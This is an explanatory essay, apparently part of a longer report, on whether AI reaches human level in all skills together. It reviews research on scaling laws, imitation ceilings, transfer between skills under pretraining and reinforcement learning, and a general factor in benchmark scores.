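Researchers disagree most about where the power law comes from. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) studies a very simple language model that predicts each word from the one before it. It assumes that a few words are very common and most are rare, and derives a scaling law that closely matches experiments on real text. That fits the idea that models learn rare items last. But *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) reports power laws in models trained on random walks through artificial networks, even when the data had no power-law structure. *Deriving neural scaling laws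 from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts how fast the loss falls as training data increases, using two measurable properties of text: how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance, and how much additional context helps to predict the next token. The formula has no adjustable constants and no discrete skills, and it matched the models the researchers trained.

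A smooth loss curve isn't evidence for the quantization model, because other processes produce the same curve. The weaker claim that a model needs enough examples of something to learn it, and so tends to learn rare things later, doesn't depend on the curve and seems unlikely to be badly wrong. The figure of 100 times the data for a skill 100 times rarer is a rough guide.

### Whether human text sets a ceiling

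How good a model gets at a skill is a separate question from when it learns it. The obvious guess is that a model trained on human writing will end up about as good as the people who wrote it.

In 2025, after Yudkowsky conceded that he had underestimated the distance between the village idiot and Einstein, a participant in an online discussion defended his old diagram, which placed the two close together. The participant argued that language models rose quickly to roughly human level because they learned from text written by humans, then slowed down because the easy data ran out. Examples of ordinary thinking are easy to download from the internet, but examples of brilliant thinking are scarce. On this account, progress slowed because of a shortage of data, so the slowdown isn't evidence of how far apart ordinary and brilliant minds are. A machine that didn't learn by imitation might still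 cross the gap very quickly.

This explanation is convenient for people who expect a fast takeoff, but it weakens the argument from pretraining. If pretraining brings AI to the level of ordinary writers and then runs short of examples, some other kind of training has to take AI past the best humans.

Imitation would also bring a model to a different point in the human range for each skill, depending on who writes about the subject. For example, most people who publish on tensor calculus can do it, but most people who write about football can't play it very well.

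Yudkowsky himself had argued two years earlier that training on human text sets no such ceiling. His post *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) describes a hypothetical web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The person who made the list only had to pick two primes and multiply them. A model that reads from left to right reads the product first and has to factor it to predict what follows, which is far harder when the primes are large. Similarly, the author of a scientific paper's results section ran the experiment and wrote down what happened, whereas the model has to predict the outcome.

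Even ordinary mistakes are harder to predict than to make. Misspelling a word takes no special ability, but to predict the misspelling, a model has to know something about the person who made it. A writer may also spend hours on a paragraph that the model has to predict as it goes along. Yudkowsky concludes that predicting text is a harder task than being a human.

Some of his readers accepted the conclusion about ceilings but objected to his argument for it. They said that a perfect score at prediction would take superhuman ability, but so would a perfect score at many other tasks, including some that humans face. For example, human brains try to predict what their eyes will see next, and nobody can do this perfectly, but trying has not made anyone superhuman. How well a system does depends on its design and training as well as on the best possible score. Defenders answered that the post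 claims only that prediction keeps rewarding improvement beyond human level, and it seems right if read that way.

Pretraining has no ceiling at human level, but the pressure to go beyond it may be weak. Yudkowsky says that GPT obviously won't factor the products of large primes. Lists of such products are a tiny fraction of the internet, so even a model that could learn to factor them would lower its average loss by very little. If models learn skills roughly in order of usefulness, they would learn most superhuman prediction skills late.

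### Beating the players in the data

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used chess to test whether a model can surpass the people it learned from. They trained models of 50 million parameters on human games from Lichess, a free chess website, to predict the next character in the written record of each game. They did not show the models a board or give them the rules. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players up to 1300, and a third on games by players up to 1500. Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and lost any game in which it failed five times in a row to produce a legal move.

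The results depended on a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each move as often as it expects a human to play it. Near zero, it almost always picks the move it thinks most likely. These are the approximate ratings with the temperature near zero:

| Highest-rated player in the data | Model's rating |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1450–1500 |
| 1300 | 1500 |
| 1500 | no better than the data |

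The two models that learned from weaker players clearly surpassed everyone in their data. Zhang and colleagues explain this as a majority vote. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move, and the rest make six different mistakes, 10% each. A model that copies these proportions finds the best move 40% of the time, while one that always picks the most common move finds it every time. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a model run at a temperature of 1 never does better than the best of the players it copies.

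Most of the benefit comes from a few positions, as one would expect if the vote mainly prevents blunders. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions.

A vote only helps when people make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that the stronger group's moves varied less. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1500 player doesn't play like a 2000 player who makes random errors. If most 1500 players misunderstand the same kind of position in the same way, the majority is wrong too. Zhang and colleagues say their results show that a model can remove errors, but give no evidence that it can find solutions no human could.

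The experiment partly supports both sides. It refutes the simple view that a model can't be better than its teachers. But the models' advantage shrank from about 500 points to 200 to nothing as the teachers improved, and all three models ended up at roughly the level of a decent club player or below. If larger models trained on professional games behaved the same way, imitation would take them quickly through the lower part of the human range and then stall. Three small models in one game are too little evidence to show whether they would.

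Zhang and colleagues also prove that, besides averaging out mistakes, a model can beat every expert in its data if the experts are good at different things, because it can follow each of them where they are strong. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this skill selection and adds a third route, skill generalization, in which a model goes beyond what any of its sources knew. Skill selection is probably the most important of the three for everyday use. Few doctors are also tax lawyers and Python programmers, but a model can learn from all three professions. It can then do better across all three fields than any one person, even if it doesn't beat the specialist in any of them.

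### Whether progress slowed

If imitation explains the course of AI progress, that progress should visibly slow near human level. In the 2025 discussion, another participant replied that measurements showed no such slowdown. The length of task that AI can complete had grown at least as fast after GPT-4 as it had while developers were rapidly scaling up pretraining. Performance had also kept rising by similar amounts each time developers multiplied computing power.

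The defender of the imitation view answered that this was the wrong comparison. During a single pretraining run, a model goes from random numbers to roughly human level in months, and the developer only has to keep the computers running. Every advance since then has required new research by people. In the old picture of a fast takeoff, one process carries AI from nothing to human level and beyond, without people having to do new research partway through.

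The steady trend is good evidence against a slowdown in AI progress overall. It is much weaker evidence about pretraining, because from late 2024 developers relied increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which a model can discover methods that nobody in its training text used. If pretraining had begun to run out of expert examples at the same time, gains from reinforcement learning could have kept the combined trend steady. The slower pace of models without the reasoning feature, about 6 ECI points a year, fits this explanation, but showing that imitation had stalled would require evidence that those models once improved faster.

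### One system, with some skills late or missing

Pretraining strongly supports the premise that one system can acquire all the skills, if "all" means those that help predict text. The same loss covers grammar, arithmetic and pharmacology, and one model can learn from specialists in every field. But the skills don't all come at the same time. Rare ones tend to come late, possibly by years.

The premise that no skill depends on a missing ingredient is much harder to defend. A model can learn a skill that is merely rare if it has enough text, but text is finite. Suppose the world's usable text totaled 100 trillion tokens and a model needed 1,000 examples to learn a skill. It then couldn't learn any skill that helps on fewer than one token in 100 billion. Reading the same text again doesn't solve this. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which extends the quantization model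 to this case, assumes that repeated passes over the same text add no new rare skills. Under that assumption, larger models gain less and less, because the number of skills they can learn depends on both their size and the amount of distinct text.

A model's design may limit what it can learn from pretraining. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares a standard language model with one whose design can represent a wider range of computations, and finds that the latter needs less data and computing power to reach the same performance. It uses the quantization model to argue that a more capable design can learn more of the tasks that text contains, given the same model size and amount of data. By the same reasoning, a model whose design can't carry out some computation won't learn it, however often the text requires it.

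Some skills are barely recorded in text. A surgeon's notes describe what she did but rarely how the tissue felt, and a negotiator's emails leave out the offers he considered but didn't make. Developers can try to supply this missing information later, through post-training or private data, but then the date a skill reaches human level depends on when someone decides to work on it, as it did with chess and Go.

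## How far learning one skill improves another

A model can become good at many skills through coverage or transfer. Coverage means that the training data contain examples of every skill, and the model learns each skill from examples of that skill. Transfer means that practice in one skill improves another. A model that drafts good contracts because it has read a million contracts learned to do so through coverage. If reading computer code also improved its contracts, perhaps because code and contracts are both full of definitions and nested conditions, that would be transfer.

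For well-documented skills, the argument from general pretraining only needs the training data to cover each skill. People have written so much about law that a model could learn it even if nothing else it read helped. But text barely records some skills, such as a surgeon's sense of touch. AI can reach human level in those at the same time as in law only if getting better at other things also makes it better at them, or if developers collect the missing examples.

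### Measuring transfer

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much reading English helps a model to predict Python, a widely used programming language. They trained some models on Python alone. They trained others on English first and then fine-tuned them on Python, which means continuing the training on a smaller set of examples. For each fine-tuned model, they worked out how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed to do equally well without the English. They call this amount the effective data transferred. When Python was scarce, a simple formula fitted the results:

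D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β

- D_T is the effective data transferred, in characters of Python.
- D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, also in characters.
- N is the number of parameters in the model, leaving out those that only encode its vocabulary and the positions of words.
- k is a constant that sets the overall scale.
- α and β determine how fast the transfer grows with the amount of Python and the size of the model.

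For English to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38. Take a model with a billion parameters and a million characters of Python, which is perhaps 25,000 lines of code. A million to the power 0.18 is about 12, and a billion to the power 0.38 is about 2,630, so

D_T ≈ 19,000 × 12 × 2,630 ≈ 600 million characters

Training on English improved the model's Python as much as 600 times its Python data would have. The formula fits the measurements only roughly, though. For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, it gives a ratio of about 475, while Hernandez and colleagues measured about 1,000.

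The ratio depends heavily on how much Python there is. For the same billion-parameter model, the formula gives:

| Python available (characters) | Value of the English (characters of Python) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 260 million | 26,000 |
| 1 million | 600 million | 600 |
| 100 million | 1.4 billion | 14 |

When examples of a skill are scarce, nearly all of a model's ability at it comes from transfer. This supports the argument from pretraining, because transfer shrinks much more slowly than the number of examples. With 100 times less Python, the amount transferred falls by a factor of only 2.3, and a model about nine times larger makes up for the drop. If models grew threefold a year and other skills behaved like Python, a skill with 100 times fewer examples would arrive about two years late, compared with about four years under the quantization model, in which skills don't help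 each other.

When examples are plentiful, the advantage disappears and can even reverse. With more than 100 million characters of Python, the smallest models, with about a million parameters, did better without pretraining on English. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, because pretraining seems to leave the model's parameters in a state that later training can't easily change. They add that large models might not have this problem.

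A high ratio doesn't mean that the model is good at Python. "Scaling Laws for Transfer" extends the formula to a model the size of GPT-3 and estimates that pretraining on English alone is as useful as 370 million characters of Python, less than 2% of the 22 billion collected for the study. If half of the pretraining text is code in other programming languages, the estimate rises to 4.1 billion, still less than a fifth of the collection. The paper calls these estimates speculative because they involve models a hundred times larger than any trained for the study. The experiments also tested only one target, Python, and only prediction, so the constants for law or surgery could be very different.

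A rival formula puts a limit on transfer. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) describes the loss after fine-tuning as

loss = (G + A / p^α) × f^(−β) + E

Here p is the amount of pretraining data (plus one), f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and the other letters are constants, with α and β different from those above. As pretraining grows, A / p^α shrinks towards zero but G stays the same, so pretraining can multiply the value of the fine-tuning data by at most (1 + A/G)^(1/β). If G is large, no amount of pretraining makes up for a lack of fine-tuning examples. The two formulas don't strictly contradict each other, because one varies the size of the model and the other varies the amount of pretraining data.

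### Evidence from pretraining

The best-studied case of transfer in pretraining is the effect of computer code on other kinds of reasoning. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, pretrained 64 models with between 470 million and 2.8 billion parameters, varying how much code they read and when. One model spent the first half of its training on code and the second half mostly on ordinary text. It scored 8.8% higher on tests of reasoning in ordinary language than a model that had trained on just as many tokens, all of them ordinary text. (The percentage is relative, so a score of 50 would become about 54.)

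In another experiment they varied only the share of code. These results are relative to a model trained without any:

| Share of code | Reasoning in ordinary language | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | +3.4% | −3.4% |
| 75% | about the same | −31% |
| 100% | −18.3% | −86% |

Some reasoning ability clearly transfers from code to prose. Facts don't, because no amount of Python will tell a model who wrote *Middlemarch*.

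An experiment in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) allows a direct comparison between transfer and coverage. The researchers took a model with 1.3 billion parameters and gave it more training on code, on mathematics, or on both. On one mathematics test it scored as follows:

| Extra training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 2.9% |
| 400 billion tokens of code | 5.9% |
| 150 billion tokens of mathematics | 20.5% |
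| Code first, then mathematics | 21.9% |

Training on code raised the score by 3 points, while training on mathematics raised it by 17.6 points with less than half as many tokens. Code was a poor substitute for mathematics, even though the two subjects are closely related.

The strongest evidence that a model's skills depend on what its training data covers comes from models that work with images. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts, such as objects and activities, appeared in five collections of captioned images, then tested 34 models trained on those collections. Performance on a concept rose linearly with the logarithm of its frequency, so going from 100 examples to 1,000 helped about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

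Similarity between training and test pictures doesn't seem to fully explain why models do better on common concepts. When researchers removed the 50 million examples most similar to the test pictures from a training collection of 200 million, scores dropped, but the relationship with frequency remained. The researchers also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake. The models scored up to 20 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet, a standard test of common objects.

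The larger models were closing that gap, however, as we would expect if the argument from pretraining is right. Some rare things may also be hard to recognise for reasons besides their rarity. Many small brown snakes look alike, for example. Recognising a wormsnake depends mostly on knowing what it looks like, so transfer helps less there than in reasoning.

These are small, old models, but later work has changed the conclusion only a little. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compares 14 base models without fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on code, ordinary language, or a mixture of the two. Fine-tuning on code or the mixture gave the best result on 64% of the ordinary-language tasks and 86% of the tasks on mathematics and understanding code. Chance alone would give about 50%, since two of the four options included code, so the benefit for ordinary language looks real but modest.

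### Why reinforcement learning favours checkable answers

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt the model makes. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports small experiments in which each model made over 60,000 attempts. Scoring was automatic, and each run took about three hours on a single machine. If the attempts were legal opinions and a lawyer spent half an hour marking each one, marking one model's attempts would take more than fifteen years of full-time work.

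That is why developers have concentrated on mathematics and programming. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, tried to extend the method to six fields and had to design a way to check answers in each. In mathematics, a program compares the model's final answer with the correct one. In programming, a program runs the model's code on test cases and gives a reward only if the code passes all of them. In science, the wording of a correct answer can vary, so a second AI model judges whether the answer means the same as the reference answer.

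Good problems are scarcer in subjects where answers are harder to check. Cheng and colleagues kept 54,000 of about 162,000 mathematics problems after removing duplicates and unsuitable ones. They kept only 3,600 of 232,000 science questions, partly because they trusted the AI judge less and so filtered more strictly.

Developers can also use a reward model, an AI model trained on human ratings to predict which answers people prefer. It can score a legal opinion or a condolence letter. But it gives high scores to answers that seem good to people, and in law or medicine such answers can be wrong.

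If reinforcement learning improved only the skills it rewards, AI would advance much faster in mathematics and programming than in other skills. For AI to reach human level in all skills at once, those gains would have to spread to the other skills.

### Whether the gains spread

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models that other developers had trained to reason. Most of the models that did well at mathematics had not improved at other tasks. Gains in mathematics carried over much more often in models trained by reinforcement learning than in those trained by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce example answers word by word.

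To find out whether the training method was responsible, they trained the same base model, with 14 billion parameters, in both ways on the same mathematics problems. For supervised fine-tuning, it copied correct solutions written by a larger model. For reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and got a reward when the final answer was right. These are the average scores on four tests of each kind:

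| | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(The paper's own table gives 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores beside it average 51.0.)

Both methods taught mathematics about equally well. But supervised fine-tuning more than halved the model's performance on tasks such as answering questions in a conversation and following instructions, while reinforcement learning slightly improved it. Huan and colleagues think this is because copying another model's solutions changes a model a lot, even in ways unrelated to mathematics, whereas reinforcement learning builds on what the model already does. They found that the model's choice of words stayed closer to the original's after reinforcement learning than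 after supervised fine-tuning. The results of *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) fit this explanation. A model that learned to find counterexamples scored 55% on a general mathematics test after the imitation stage and 65% after reinforcement learning. Its original score was only 13%, largely because it didn't write its answers in the required format.

The gain in other reasoning is less general than it appears from the average, because more than half of it comes from one planning test. Reinforcement learning raised the score on that test from 10.7 to 65.4, but supervised fine-tuning did even better. Reinforcement learning also raised scores by 15 points in graduate-level science and 11 in programming, but by less than 3 on medical exam questions.

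Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Breaking Barriers*. They compared 18 models before and after reinforcement learning, using 16 tests that included law, finance and medicine. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87% in the fields the models had trained on and fell by 3.19% in the others. They then trained three copies of a small model, each on 40,000 problems from a single area. Mathematics and programming improved each other, but neither reliably improved law, finance or medicine. Training on those less structured fields helped with mathematics and programming, but the gains didn't carry over well from one such field to another.

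Different starting models may explain some of the disagreement. Huan and colleagues started with a model fresh from pretraining, which still had easy improvements to make in every field. Hu and colleagues deliberately chose models that had already learned to follow instructions, and many of those had also learned to reason. If much of the apparent transfer comes from learning how to use what pretraining taught, a model that has already learned this can't gain it again.

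The experiments by Yin and colleagues support this explanation. They started with a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters and trained copies of it on 5,000 prompts each. Training on mathematics raised the model's score on a programming test from 58.5 to 82.9, though the prompts contained almost no programming. A copy trained only on open-ended conversation, graded by a reward model, scored 79.2 on a mathematics test, close to the 79.8 of the copy trained on mathematics. Just 1,000 prompts produced nearly all of the gain in mathematics and programming. That seems too few to teach a model to program, so the training probably brought out abilities it already had. Most of the improvement in mathematics came from fewer reasoning errors rather than better formatting.

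Transfer in the other direction, from mathematics to conversation, was weaker. On a test of open-ended conversation with an AI judge, the untrained model scored 4.3, the copy trained on mathematics 29.9 and the copy trained on conversation 61.2. The score in graduate-level science stayed at 43.4 after mathematics training.

Cheng and colleagues found a similar limit. They used reinforcement learning to train models on 3,000 examples from one of six fields, then tested them on all six. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when trained on another field. They made large gains in logic puzzles, predicting a program's output and answering questions about tables only when trained on those tasks directly. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because pretraining data contain plenty of mathematics, code and science but few examples of the other three. If they're right,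 the gains from reinforcement learning spread most easily to skills that pretraining has already covered, where transfer is least needed.

Training on one skill occasionally improves a very different one by a large amount. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) post-trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on puzzles whose answers must satisfy a set of constraints. Its ceiling on very hard mathematics problems, roughly the share it can solve in at least one of many attempts, rose from 16% to 36%. Reaching 36% required a bonus for unusual correct solutions. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training on games raised algebra scores by 21.8%, although the models remained poor at the games. But a model could also learn mathematics from its pretraining text, so these results don't show that puzzles or games can teach a skill the model has never seen.

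Training on one skill can also make a model worse at another. In *Gym-V* (2026), a visual training environment, models trained on one game often improved little at others and sometimes got worse. The researchers suggest that training can teach a default strategy that works in one game but fails in the next. Transfer was especially fragile in games that take many turns, which is a bad sign for long real-world tasks. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that training on other fields interferes more with mathematics and science than with puzzles and logic.

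Nearly all these experiments use models far smaller than the best current ones, and larger models might transfer more. *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks* (2025) provides some evidence from larger models, comparing models such as DeepSeek V3 with versions trained to reason. Reasoning training clearly helped with formal problems and following instructions, but results on language tasks were mixed.

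Developers might also be able to choose training that transfers better to other skills. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) finds that the amount of transfer depends strongly on the field a model practises, and proposes a schedule that favours fields whose training updates also help the others. This could make a model's skill levels more even, though much of that effect would then be due to the developers' choice of exercises.

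### How much transfer the argument needs

The toy model gives a rough estimate of how much transfer is needed for a skill that developers can't train directly. Suppose programming gains 15 points a year from direct training, and another skill improves only by transfer. Both start 15 points below the human range, so AI enters the range in programming after one year. AI has to gain at least 10 points a year in the other skill, or two thirds of the direct rate, to enter the range there within six months of programming. If both skills start 45 points below the range, the other skill has to improve at 86% of the direct rate to meet the same six-month limit.

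The experiments give a loosely comparable figure if we divide the gain from training on something else by the gain from training on the skill itself:

| Training | Test | Share of the direct gain |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Mathematics | 17% |
| Conversation | Mathematics | 93% |
| Conversation | Hardest competition mathematics | 61% |
| Mathematics | Conversation | 45% |

The top row comes from *DeepSeekMath* and the rest from Yin and colleagues. A point on a test isn't the same as a point of underlying ability, so these figures are only a rough guide. One figure is high enough even for the stricter requirement, but it is the figure for mathematics, which pretraining covers well. At 45%, a skill that starts 15 points below the human range would enter it more than a year after programming, and one that starts 45 points below would enter it almost four years after.

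Law and medicine don't need this much transfer, because pretraining covers them. But they may fall behind if reinforcement learning speeds up programming and the gains don't carry over to them. Suppose programming and law both started 15 points below the human range. If programming gained 15 points a year and law gained only 6, the pace of models without the reasoning feature, law would reach the range 18 months after programming.

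The argument depends most on transfer for skills that text barely records, and the evidence is weakest for those skills. None of these experiments tested anything like a surgeon's sense of touch. The closest substitutes are logic, program-output and table problems, which Cheng and colleagues believe are rare in pretraining data. Models made little progress on those problems without direct practice.

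## Whether a single general ability lies behind AI test scores

If one ability underlies every skill, a model that scores higher than another on mathematics tests should usually score higher on law tests too. Psychologists have studied this pattern in people for more than a century, and researchers now apply the same methods to AI models.

### Spearman's g

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. For example, someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than most people to be quick at mental arithmetic. Spearman proposed that a single quantity accounts for this, and he called it g, for general intelligence.

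The pattern has held up across many populations and sets of tests. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), one common factor, g, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in human scores (variance is a standard measure of how much scores differ). When researchers put together sets of tests independently, the resulting values of g correlate above 0.95. g also predicts how well people do at school and at work.

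That makes g a good statistical summary, but it may not correspond to any one thing in the brain. A price index summarises thousands of prices that tend to rise together, and nobody thinks the index makes bread more expensive. At least three theories explain the correlations without a single mechanism:

- **Sampling theory** (Godfrey Thomson, 1916) holds that each test draws on many small abilities, and that any two tests have some of them in common. Suppose a mind has 100 independent small abilities and each test uses 50 of them at random. Two tests will share about 25, or half of what each one uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5.
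- **Mutualism** (van der Maas and colleagues, 2006) holds that separate abilities help each other grow. A child who reads a lot learns more words, and knowing more words makes reading easier.
- **Process overlap theory** (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) holds that different tests need some of the same mental processes, such as attention. Someone who easily loses track will do badly both at long division and at following a complicated story.

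Similar explanations could apply to AI. The quantization model, in which professions share many small units of knowledge, is close to sampling theory, and transfer between skills resembles mutualism. The argument from pretraining requires skills to rise together as AI improves. Any of these explanations would allow that, so the argument doesn't depend on which one is right.

### Treating models as test-takers

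To look for a common factor in AI, researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, as if the models were pupils sitting a series of exams. They then work out how much of the variance they could reproduce if they knew only one number about each model. In principal component analysis, this number is a weighted sum of the model's benchmark scores, with the weights chosen to reproduce as much of the variance as possible. If there are K benchmarks and every pair correlates at r, this first component accounts for

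share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

If four benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.9, the first principal component explains 92.5% of the variance in their scores. It would still explain 25% if the benchmarks were unrelated, because each one contributes a quarter of the total variance. A share of 60% is therefore weaker evidence of a single general ability with four benchmarks than with forty.

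Factor analysis, a related method, excludes variance peculiar to one benchmark, such as that caused by badly worded questions, and divides up only the variance that the benchmarks share. Its percentages are therefore not directly comparable with those from principal components. With either method, researchers often use parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep. It keeps a factor only if it is larger than those found in random data of the same size.

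The ECI assumes a single ability from the start. Its formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_b × (C_m − D_b)))

- C_m is the capability of model m, which is its ECI.
- D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. A model whose ECI equals the difficulty should score 50%.
- a_b is the slope of benchmark b, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases.

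For example, Epoch AI puts the difficulty of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, at 145.4 and its slope at 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty, and 0.21 × 4.6 is about 0.97, so the model should score 1 / (1 + e^(−0.97)), or 72%. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, is equally difficult but has a slope of only 0.08, so the same model should score 59% on it.

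A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 more to do the same on WeirdML. At 15 points a year, that takes about ten months on ARC-AGI and more than two years on WeirdML. So even if a single ability explained every score perfectly, AI could improve much faster on some tests than on others.

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the benchmark scores, without using release dates or computing power. The procedure would produce an ECI for every model even if there were no general ability, so the evidence for one has to come from how well the formula fits the scores, not from the index itself.

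A formula that gives each model a single capability number fits benchmark scores fairly well. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed it and, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They acknowledge that no single number captures everything a model can do, but on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for 81% of the variance on average. That figure somewhat overstates the fit, because they had fitted the formula to the same scores. As a more independent check, they compared their capability estimates with METR's time horizons, fitting a line to about 60% of the models METR had measured and testing it on the rest. On those remaining models, the line accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon.

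### How much one factor explains

Every large study finds that AI benchmark scores correlate positively. Epoch AI compared how models rank on different benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73. The correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same field, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different fields, though one passage of Epoch's write-up swaps these two figures. If skills were largely separate, the gap between the same-field and cross-field correlations should be much larger.

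In a study of 591 models on 12 tests, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) found an average correlation of 0.73 between test scores. Krakauer reports that a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call this factor general achievement, because it looked more like accumulated knowledge than an ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and also found one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard. It had 96 entries with scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study, counting the same model at different reasoning settings separately. The first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the variance, and parallel analysis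 kept only one factor.

Zhu was particularly interested in four benchmarks that imitate paid work. One of them, GDPval, compares models' answers to professional tasks, and another tests whether a model can carry out banking procedures. The four did not form a factor of their own, separate from academic questions, under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance.

Other researchers have found several factors. Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three among 29 models on 27 tasks. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) used parallel analysis on the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 reasoning tasks and retained five factors. These results conflict less than they seem to. With thousands of models, parallel analysis can detect small factors that would be indistinguishable from noise with a hundred, and even in Kearns's data one factor accounted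 for 72% of the shared variance. The number of factors also depends on the rule for retaining them, so the share of variance explained by the first factor is more informative than the number of factors.

The choice of tests matters at least as much. Most of these benchmarks consist of written questions on academic subjects, mathematics or programming. Haznitrama and colleagues also tested models on Raven's matrices, a standard psychological test of the ability to solve new problems. The test-taker has to work out the missing pattern in a three-by-three grid. When the models saw the grids as images, their scores had almost no correlation (0.09) with their average on ordinary benchmarks. This result is an exception, but it is based on at most ten models, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

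### What one number leaves out

If a single ability fully explained AI test scores, the differences between models left after accounting for it would be random. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines those differences in the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The first principal component accounted for about half the variance, and the second was of borderline statistical significance by parallel analysis.

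This second component was high for models that did well on agentic tasks, in which a model uses a computer or does office work over many steps, and low for models that did well on vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all made by OpenAI.

Ho and colleagues also noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its general capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted, while Google's Gemini models did better.

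The relative order of skills differs between developers' models, which is evidence against a single underlying ability, though the effect is small in these data. The differences match what Anthropic is known to have concentrated on, which suggests that developers can improve some skills more than others.

Zhu tested how much information a single average loses by hiding a benchmark and predicting each model's score on it from its scores on the other eleven. For the four work-like benchmarks, the average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance. Using three factors instead explained 81%, a gain that was small but too consistent to be chance. Three factors also gave better predictions for seven of the other eight benchmarks. These results come from linear methods, which add up weighted scores. The single average did better with methods based on decision trees, but those methods made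 larger errors overall. One number therefore seems to be enough for most purposes, although a second or third adds a little information.

### Whether the general factor is getting weaker

The studies so far mix models from different years. Krakauer asks whether the general factor has changed over time. If pretraining produced it, it might weaken as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, as Sutskever suspects.

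Krakauer collected the published scores of 39 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to the models of late 2025, on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the possible scores were missing, because few old models have scores on new benchmarks, or new models on old ones. Among the eight benchmarks with enough overlap, all 28 pairs correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.82. On five benchmarks for which 19 models had complete scores, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance, far more than is usual in people.

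He then divided the models by release date and analysed each group separately on four benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programs).

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 – February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 – March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April – September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
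| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

According to Krakauer, the general factor was strongest while every developer was scaling up the same recipe, and weakened as they began to specialise. The last group of models includes the first reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1.

The fall to 64% would be important if it were reliable, but it comes from four models, which Krakauer himself says is too few for a significance test. Even if the four models' scores were unrelated random numbers, the first component would account for about 60% of the variance on average, because some pattern nearly always appears with so few models. The last row is therefore almost no evidence in either direction.

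Scores on different benchmarks may also correlate weakly among the newest models because those scores are close to the maximum. Once models score above 90% on a benchmark, most of the remaining differences may come from luck and faulty questions. Correlations would then fall even if a single ability still determined how good the models were. Krakauer points out that benchmarks become useless for this kind of analysis when scores near the maximum.

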